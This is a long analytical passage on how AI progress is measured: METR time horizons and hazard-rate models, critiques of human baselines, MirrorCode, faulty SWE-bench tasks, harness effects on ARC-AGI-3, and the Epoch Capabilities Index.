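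ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks, and the public data cannot rule this out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they should, and METR would be underestimating the growth in horizons. Kwa, writing for METR, reports a related concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the measured speed-up in progress in 2025. Some of the estimates are unreliable. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that METR's dataset lists at 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

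The quality of the human data matters even more when AI success is judged against human success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a horizon as the longest task on which an AI system succeeds more often than METR's baseliners. Measured this way, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The figure in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* comes from this method and is equivalent to 3.7 million work-years.

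The same post calculates that Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 35.9 minutes, assuming better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks. The author points out that the predicted date for human-level performance moves only from early to late 2026. Even so, a horizon that depends this much on how hard the baseliners tried does not usefully describe what the model can do.

### Whether agents have a half-life

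The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that agents fail more often on longer tasks because a task is a series of steps, and failing at any step can end the attempt. If the risk of failure per minute of human time (the *hazard rate*) is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

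The half-life is the 50% horizon, *h*, so the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

To find the 80% horizon, set the chance to 0.8:

2^(−t/h) = 0.8

t/h = log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32

If the hazard is constant, every agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite, so its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The more recent figures of 42 and 320 minutes give a ratio of 0.13. METR takes both horizons from one fitted curve, so this compares the constant-hazard curve with another curve rather than with raw success rates. Still, the large gap suggests that Opus 4.5 fails on short tasks much more often than a constant hazard would predict.

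Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more general curve, called a Weibull curve, to METR's data:

P(success) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ (lambda) sets the time scale and *k* determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original model, a lower *k* means the hazard falls, and a higher *k* means it rises. Hamilton found a *k* significantly below 1 for every AI model. Most were around 0.6, while METR's human baseliners had a *k* of about 0.37. So if an agent and a person had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

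The 80% horizon is now 0.32^(1/k) times the 50% horizon, or 0.15 times when *k* is 0.6, which is much closer to Opus 4.5's results. The original ratio of 0.09 had led Ord to expect a *k* closer to the human one, so he was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate put Opus 4.5's *k* near those of the other agents. The newer ratio of 0.13 makes that estimate less surprising.

METR's curve compares different tasks, so the same pattern can arise even when the hazard within each task is constant. The curve therefore doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work, as they might if getting through the first hour meant they had understood the task.

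Suppose that half the tasks of every length are tricky, with a half-life of ten minutes, and the other half are straightforward, with a half-life of ten hours. An agent would complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The success rate would fall by 53 percentage points over the first hour and by only 4 over the second, because the agent would fail nearly all the tricky tasks that last an hour, and its successes at both lengths would come almost entirely from the straightforward ones. The hazard would therefore seem to fall sharply with task length, even though it is constant for each kind of task.

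Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with either a constant or a rising hazard within each task. If the ratio is below a quarter, as it is for Opus 4.5, the curve is also compatible with a falling hazard. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations, because they all produce the same curve.

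Running the agent twice on each task can help show whether the hazard changes within tasks. In the example, both runs succeed on 44% of one-hour tasks, and a single run succeeds on 44% of two-hour tasks. These rates always match when hazards are constant within tasks, because two one-hour runs carry the same total risk of failure as one two-hour run. If the hazard rises within tasks, the rate at which both runs succeed on one-hour tasks matches the single-run rate on tasks shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the matching tasks are longer than two hours.

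Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. On the original suite, all five leading models showed signs of a rising hazard. On the newer suite, nine of the ten leading models showed these signs, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

The test also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task. If it doesn't, the apparent rise may only mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. Zhao concludes that researchers would need to give agents the same task at several lengths to decide between these explanations.

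Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If success depended only on how long the task takes a human, and each attempt were independent, that would happen in about 60% of cases. Much of an agent's failure rate therefore seems to come from particular tasks it can't do, and less from chance failures that could happen on any task.

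The choice of curve matters most to someone who needs high reliability. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although METR's curve fits only slightly better. The differences are smaller at lower success rates. In an analysis for METR, Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. The reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A reply to *How to game the METR plot* says that the exponential trend appears with many different curves.

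### Witkin's objections and METR's replies

Better statistics cannot fix a poor choice of tasks or people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which they expected to distinguish real work from their tests. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

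The 30% figure describes the models of early 2025, so it is not evidence about current ones. When METR announced the original paper, it said that various subsets of its tasks showed similar trends, though with more noise. It also said that a tenfold error in the horizons would change the predicted arrival of a given ability by only about two years. But Kwa concedes part of Witkin's point, agreeing that a test made of tasks that software can grade will tend to overestimate performance on real work, because developers train models extensively on such tasks. Naam makes a similar argument from company records.

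Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. He found public solutions for 11 of the 35 task families he identified in the original suite. When Barry left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, with Opus 4.6 the exception. However, METR counts 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the newer suite as public, so Barry may not have excluded all the tasks that concern Witkin.

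Witkin's most serious objection is to METR's sample of human baseliners. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts and had about three successful attempts per HCAST task. He argues that nobody can generalize from so few people in one social network to software engineers as a whole.

Kwa replies that METR intended to time skilled professionals, and that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be even faster. He considers it more important that METR used the same approach throughout. Random errors in the times have little effect on the trend because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

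ErnestScribbler's results support Kwa on the doubling time but Witkin on the horizons themselves, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Witkin's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a model can do five hours of human work than against the claim that horizons double every few months.

Witkin also points out that METR paid baseliners by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. METR tried to offset this with bonuses. Suppose a task takes four hours on average and the baseliner earns $100 an hour. Success brings a bonus of $200, and beating everyone else's time brings $400. Spending four extra hours also brings $400, without having to beat anyone. Slow work would make tasks look longer than they are. But the baseliner could also earn more bonuses by moving on to another task, an incentive to give up early that Kwa and colleagues described.

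Human time also depends on familiarity with the code. In METR's small comparison, contractors were many times slower than maintainers. METR advises reading its horizons as the time a newcomer would need, which makes the measurement consistent, but most companies would compare an agent with an employee who already knows the code.

The gap between newcomers' and insiders' times probably also gets proportionally smaller as tasks get longer. A newcomer has to learn how a project works only once, which might take up most of the time on an hour-long task but only a small part of it on a month-long one. If so, horizons measured in insiders' time would be shorter than METR's but would grow faster.

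### Outside software

METR's supporters sometimes defend the trend by pointing out that benchmarks in other fields show a similar pattern. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin replies that these benchmarks share METR's problems. He says that many of their human times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, that the tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and that AI companies train their models for all of these benchmarks. If he is right, the agreement between the benchmarks is much weaker evidence for the trend than agreement between independent measurements would be.

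In some fields, human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success in answering questions about videos, and questioned whether a time horizon was meaningful there. They also cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

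Human time can fail to predict difficulty for AI in software too. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, and a job's price ought to reflect the hours it takes. OpenAI found no correlation between price and its models' success rates. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests AI agents on 108 office, creative and personal computer tasks. In one, the agent has to claim back expenses through an old company website. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, match it to emails and bank records, and ask the user about an inconsistency. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the task.

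The median task in *OSWORLD 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the tasks, even in its strongest configuration. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks, which would suggest that the best agents should complete most tasks of 1.6 hours.

Human time gives some indication of difficulty here, since agents complete almost none of the longest tasks, but they also often fail on tasks that people find easy. The agents are usually competent at the individual steps, and Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available marks with credit for partly finished work. They tend to fail because they forget a condition the user set, guess when they should ask, or miss information that arrives while they are working. For example, an agent can fail a whole task because it misses a late email, even though reading that email adds only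 seconds to a person's time.

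## Tasks that would take people weeks, months or a year

The longest task in METR's January suite takes a person about 30 hours, and a work-year is 67 times as long. Testers can give an agent a project of that size and see whether it succeeds, but finding out how long the project would take a person is much harder.

### Why nobody times a year of work

One attempt at a year-long task would take 2,000 hours, about four-fifths of the time that people spent on METR's whole original suite. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, it would cost $100,000. Each task would need more than one attempt because people's times vary so much. If each task needed three successes and half of all attempts failed, as in HCAST, a suite of 30 year-long tasks would need about 180 attempts and cost $18 million before bonuses.

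The results would also come late. If horizons double every four months, they would grow eightfold during the year the baseliners spend on a task. The baseliners would also have to work without AI for that whole year. METR reported in February 2026 that it had to redesign a study of programmers' productivity because of selection effects from wider AI adoption.

The cheapest substitute for timing people is an expert's estimate of how long the task would take. Estimates by METR's researchers are usually within a factor of four of the actual time, but METR could only check this on tasks short enough to time. If the error is similar for longer projects, one that an expert estimates at 500 hours could easily take 125 hours or 2,000, which is about three weeks or a year of full-time work.

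Records of past projects usually show what people achieved but not how many hours they spent. METR had to reconstruct the hours for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed.

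At that rate, the whole 33-fold speed-up would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three work-years. The rate probably wasn't constant, because early gains tend to be easier to find, and METR considers the 16-hour figure very uncertain. The contributors also said that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work, so an estimate based on the finished code would miss that time.

Counting lines of code has the same weakness. It measures how much code people kept, but the same number of lines can take very different amounts of work.

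Researchers can also choose a task whose finished result already exists. The result proves that the task is possible and gives testers something to compare the agent's work with, but it doesn't show how long the task would take a person either.

### MirrorCode

METR funded a benchmark of this kind and developed it with Epoch AI. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

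In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent gets some test cases and a program it can run without seeing the source code. It has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. It has no internet access, and it must also pass hidden tests, so it can't succeed by storing the answers to the visible ones. *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, compression and cryptography software, and interpreters for programming languages.

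In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to reimplement gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Under the benchmark's strict rule, this is not a complete solution, though most users of the toolkit would never notice the failure.

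Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same task. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or 4% to 34% of a work-year. The two ends of the range are about three doublings apart, which is a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

The line count doesn't narrow the range much. An engineer who finished in 80 hours would have written 200 lines an hour, and one who took 680 hours would have written about 24. Both speeds are plausible for different parts of the same program. An engineer might adapt one command into ten similar ones in a morning, then spend two days on a few lines that handle an awkward file format.

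It is also unclear how far gotree is one connected task. Dividing the estimate by 40 commands gives only 2 to 17 hours per command, so the project could be closer to the museum's catalogue than to its history book. But the commands have to share code for reading and storing data, and a bad early decision about that code would cause problems in all of them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's developers as saying that without the source code, the agent has to devise a structure for the entire program.

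The original programs are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found no sign of it for several programs that agents had reimplemented, but did find signs of it for some that they had failed to reimplement. It concludes that memorization may have helped but doesn't explain most of the results.

The budget also matters. Epoch AI says that many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per attempt, even for work that would take a person weeks. A $10 limit would have stopped the agent after it had spent 4% of what gotree cost, and the benchmark would have recorded a failure. One run on a larger program lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. According to a summary in *Links for 2026-04-12* (axisofordinary, 2026), agents in April were still making progress on harder programs when they ran out of tokens.

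Even with larger budgets, models still fail some tasks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Clark quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and succeeded only on simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's public leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages. It allows three attempts per task, with limits of 10 billion tokens and seven days, so the 19-day run would have exceeded the time limit.

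A task is unusually favourable to an agent when it can test its program against the original. If the agent doesn't know what gotree does with an empty file, it can run the original on one and see. A programmer who builds something new has to ask the customer, who may not have thought about it or may change her mind after seeing the result. The MirrorCode agent never has to decide what the program should do, and it knows from the start that a solution exists. The tests compare only the output, so nobody checks whether a colleague could maintain the code. The museum's curator has none of these advantages, because she has no finished history to compare chapter two with.

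### Whether easy checking explains the long horizons

Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that agents have much longer horizons on some software tasks than METR's figures suggest. She mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large game to run on a different system, tasks that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but they lead her to think that agents already have horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, which are more precisely specified than METR's own.

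There are two reasons to expect such a gap. First, developers can train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when software can judge each attempt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the faster progress it found, mostly in programming and mathematics, may not extend to tasks harder to verify. Second, tests help while the agent is working, because they can reveal a mistake before the agent builds on it.

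In MirrorCode, Opus 4.6 also reimplemented gotree, which allows a comparison using a single model. The estimated time a person would need for gotree is 7 to 57 times the model's 12-hour horizon. This is limited support for Cotra, because a 50% horizon doesn't rule out successes on much longer tasks. If Opus 4.6's success rate falls with task length as steeply as in the worked example for Opus 4.5, METR's formula gives it a 25% chance on an 80-hour task and a 9% chance on a 680-hour one. A few successes at these lengths are unsurprising, especially since people are more likely to publicise an agent that builds a compiler than one that fails to.

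The 56% score is better evidence because it covers many programs. Converting it to a time horizon would require estimating how long each program would take a person to write, and if the gotree estimate is typical, those estimates could be several times too high or too low.

The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that AI models can struggle to make progress even when results are easy to check. The result is a training time on standard hardware, which a computer can measure. METR gave six models an already highly optimized version and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. At METR's rate of 16 hours of human work per 1%, that gain equals only about 24 hours.

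The agent gets more useful feedback in MirrorCode than in the speedrun. When a MirrorCode test fails, the agent can see which command is wrong and what the correct output looks like. If a speedrun idea fails, the agent learns only that this idea didn't work, and an apparent success may be random variation in training time. It also doesn't know whether a faster method exists.

Company records also don't show agents consistently doing better on work that is easier to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, even though programmers can test at least some of that code automatically. For all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate was 46% in October.

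Cotra is probably right that agents can handle much longer tasks when the specification is nearly complete and frequent tests show exactly what is wrong. There is less evidence that they can handle equally long tasks in every case where software can check the final result.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes longer and more open-ended tasks that cover both kinds of work. According to Newsroom America, summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

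In one of the open-ended tasks, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score the design. An evaluation can run without errors and still be worthless, because it might reward lucky guesses or measure how well a model follows odd formatting instructions when the designer meant to measure reasoning. No quick test would reveal these flaws, so a researcher has to think about what a high score would mean.

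Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These findings are compatible only if the bar is lower than usefulness to METR, for example if a competent design can meet it even though nobody at METR would want to run it. Either way, the models have improved at designing evaluations, but METR can't yet hand the job over to them.

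Models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. In September, METR (2026) had used a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it examined Opus 5.5 before release. The test is a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings. It is relevant to AI research because researchers often have to choose between directions long before an experiment can show which one is right.

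Rating an argument probably takes a person minutes, not weeks, so the length of the task can't explain why models do badly. A poor result is also harder to interpret than a failed software test. If the standard is agreement with human raters, a model could lose marks for noticing a flaw they missed. Testers could ask the raters to reconsider after reading the model's reasons, but that takes more expert time and might only show that the model is persuasive.

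Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain hard to establish. Estimating a doubling time requires many tasks of different lengths and results from several generations of models. When experts have to judge each result, testers can complete far fewer runs, and the experts' standards may change from year to year.

### Extrapolating to a work-year

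Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The number of doublings from there to a work-year is:

log₂(2,000 / 16) = log₂ 125 ≈ 7.0

How long this takes depends on the doubling time. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, seven doublings from the 16-hour figure METR published in May 2026 would take 25 months, until June 2028. At the older rate of about one doubling every seven months, they would take 49 months, until June 2030.

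A more recent starting point is Benjamin Todd's estimate, reported by Naam, that the best available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, inferred this from Anthropic's internal capability index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. He didn't measure it on a task suite. The table treats his figure as a 50% horizon and also includes the 80% horizon of four hours that Naam gives for Mythos Preview.

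| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Mythos Preview, 50%) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |
| 30–40 hours (Todd's estimate) | 5.6–6.1 | 20–22 months | 40–42 months |
| 4 hours (Mythos Preview, 80%) | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |

Todd's estimate, counted from November 2026, gives dates between July and September 2028 at the faster rate and between March and May 2030 at the slower one. These are close to the dates from the 16-hour figure because the starting horizon is about twice as long but the count starts six months later.

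The required success rate makes more difference to the date. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. Requiring 80% adds two doublings, which delays the date by 7 months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. A company paying for a year-long project might well want a success rate above 80%.

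The faster rate may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* itself predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. Developers have been able to increase that share quickly because it started small, but they can't keep doing so once it is large.

Cotra's forecasts show how uncertain extrapolation is over even one year. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. If Todd's estimate is right, her original forecast was closer. But his method depends on the past relationship between index scores and horizons, and METR's January suite can't show which forecast was closer because it has no tasks that long.

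Extrapolating to 2,000 hours also assumes that difficulty keeps rising with human time in the same way. If difficulty levels off between a week and a year, as Nguyen and Fithian found for much shorter tasks, horizons could reach a work-year much sooner than the table shows. They could take much longer to get there if difficulty instead rises faster for long projects, for example because early mistakes accumulate.

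Even if all these assumptions hold, the result applies only to tasks like those in the suite. It would be the date when an agent could complete half of a collection of year-long software projects with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It could not be used to estimate when an agent could write the curator's book or do a year of original research.

Like Ngo, Cotra suspects that most very long projects are collections of shorter tasks, which she thinks take a few weeks each. People routinely divide a month's work among a team, but they can hardly divide an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a project wouldn't count as harder just because it has more separate parts.

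Cotra suggests that agents might not need a 2,000-hour horizon to do year-long projects. Some could manage and divide the work while others did the pieces and kept detailed records. Consistent success on 80-hour tasks might then be enough. Starting from 16 hours, an 80-hour horizon is 2.3 doublings away, which would take 8 months at the faster rate or 16 at the slower one. However, "consistent" implies a success rate well above 50%.

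Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on large projects benefit from understanding the whole project. She guesses that dividing a six-month project into pieces that don't require this understanding might take two months. Two months is about 330 hours of human work. Going from a 50% horizon of 16 hours to one of 330 hours would take 4.4 doublings, or 16 months at the faster rate and 31 months at the slower one.

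## Benchmark scores and indices that combine them

Most announcements of new AI models report benchmark scores, usually as percentages, rather than time horizons. A percentage shows how much of a benchmark a system got right in one test, but not how hard the tasks were, whether anyone could have solved them, or how much the harness helped.

Even a correct percentage can be hard to interpret. Guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, so a score of 30% may show almost no ability. Epoch AI points out that two models of different ability can both score 0% or both score 100%. A benchmark is only useful for comparing models while their scores are between those extremes.

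### Faulty tasks

In a SWE-bench task, an agent gets the code of a real software project and a description of a reported problem, and has to write a fix, which automatic tests then check. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a set of 500 of these tasks that human reviewers had checked. It became a standard measure of coding ability.

OpenAI withdrew its support for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have meant that progress in coding was slowing. Auditors examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

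That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them as written, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only about three more points. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about coding ability.

OpenAI also found that models had increasingly been exposed to the answers, because the tasks come from public code that developers use for training. It recommended a harder benchmark, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that SWE-bench Pro's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified uses only Python.

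A few months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some of these tasks are too strict, too vague, or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

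Broken tasks can lower a model's score, while copied answers can raise it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 30 of them are broken. A model that solves 63 of the 70 sound tasks and none of the broken ones scores 63%, even though it solves 90% of the tasks that can be solved legitimately. A weaker model solves only 50 sound tasks but passes 15 broken ones because it has memorised the original fixes, so it scores 65% and ranks higher.

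### One model, two scores

Even when every task is sound, a score can depend heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model had scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% on this benchmark.

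The lower score came from the benchmark's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. A person would also play a long game worse if they kept forgetting everything except their notes.

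The two tests also used different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at a lower setting. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% in the adapter. The harness therefore explains the gap much better than the effort setting does. The higher-scoring test cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

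The choice of harness is part of elicitation. Two testers who made no mistakes would still have reported very different abilities for the same model if one had used only the Standard harness and the other only the adapter.

The right score to use depends on the question, and comparing models requires scores from the same harness. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gap is 55 percentage points instead of 92.

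The 99.9% score is more relevant to assessing what Astra could do for a determined user, because users can choose their own harness and would want a good one. A harness can also do part of the task itself, for instance if its designers build in hints about the games. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since ARC Prize describes only memory features.

Using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If a model was trained to rely on its earlier reasoning, its score may drop more than others' when the harness discards that reasoning. A low score shows only that a system did poorly in one set-up. Without the adapter test, 62.7% might have looked like the limit of what Astra could do.

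### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks so that researchers can keep following progress after any one of them saturates. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index currently uses 41.

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item-response theory, but treats each benchmark as if it were a single exam question. Every model gets one number for its capability, *C*, and every benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α (alpha). The predicted score is:

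score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21, and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an index value of 150:

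ARC-AGI: x = 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97, so the predicted score is 72%

WeirdML: x = 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.37, so the predicted score is 59%

A model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better for separating models of similar ability, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

The formula also lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.14, and model B scores 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. A score of 80% means that x is 1.386, and dividing by 0.14 gives about 10 points. Model B's capability is therefore about 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and about 10 points below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are about 20 points apart. If model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark and model C scores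 50% on the hard one, model C is about 20 points more capable than model A.

The software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They gave the software no data on the models' release dates or computing power. Epoch AI now fits the index with a method that also produces a range of plausible values for each model. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, so an index value is meaningful only in comparison with others.

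The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but there are exceptions. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Two models with the same index value can therefore be good at different things.

Combining benchmarks doesn't remove their faults. Broken tasks limit how high scores can go, and many of the results come from outside testers who used different harnesses. If a better harness raised a model's score on ARC-AGI from 20% to 80%, that benchmark alone would suggest a gain of 13 points on the combined index. In Epoch AI's data, the best models have taken almost a year to gain that much.

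### Straight lines and exponential curves

Since September 2024, the best index value has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year. METR's time horizons for many of the same models have risen exponentially. The choice of measure can therefore change the answer to questions such as whether AI progress sped up after GPT-5.

The table compares the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. It uses METR's corrected 50% horizons, which are about four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

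| Measure | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 | Change in yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 23.8 | 5.0 | about the same |
| Hours added to the horizon | 2.9 | 9 | 15 times as fast |
| Doublings of the horizon | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 times as fast |

All three rows describe the same models, and the arithmetic in each is correct. The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but a more precise one would not make the rows agree.

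Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of these measures can settle how fast AI is improving. To say that one improvement is twice as large as another, people need a scale with equal units, such as degrees Celsius, where a rise from 20 to 30 is the same size as a rise from 30 to 40. Lewis thinks that AI benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Similarly, a student who gets six questions right isn't necessarily 50% better at maths than one who gets four.

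The index converts percentages into points, but this may not solve the problem because, as Lewis points out, the size of a point depends on the curve in the formula. On Epoch AI's curve, going from 88% to 98% takes nearly five times as many points as going from 50% to 60%. If the curve were a straight line that stopped at 0% and 100%, both gains would take the same number of points. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it fitted the data about as well. The data therefore can't show which units are right, although Lewis accepts that the choice makes little difference to the overall trend.

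Lewis is more worried that benchmarks change along with the models. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate the best current models, and AI companies train their models for similar tasks. Around 2024, developers introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Many new benchmarks then tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited these models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones.

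This matters because both the index and METR's time horizons appear to show faster progress from 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the index's yearly growth nearly doubled around April of that year. Lewis suggests that both measures may have the same distortion, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than people often assume. METR's suite joins very short SWAA tasks to longer HCAST ones, and the apparent acceleration begins at about the point where models move from SWAA to HCAST. If small gains in ability raise scores more on HCAST than on SWAA, steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration.

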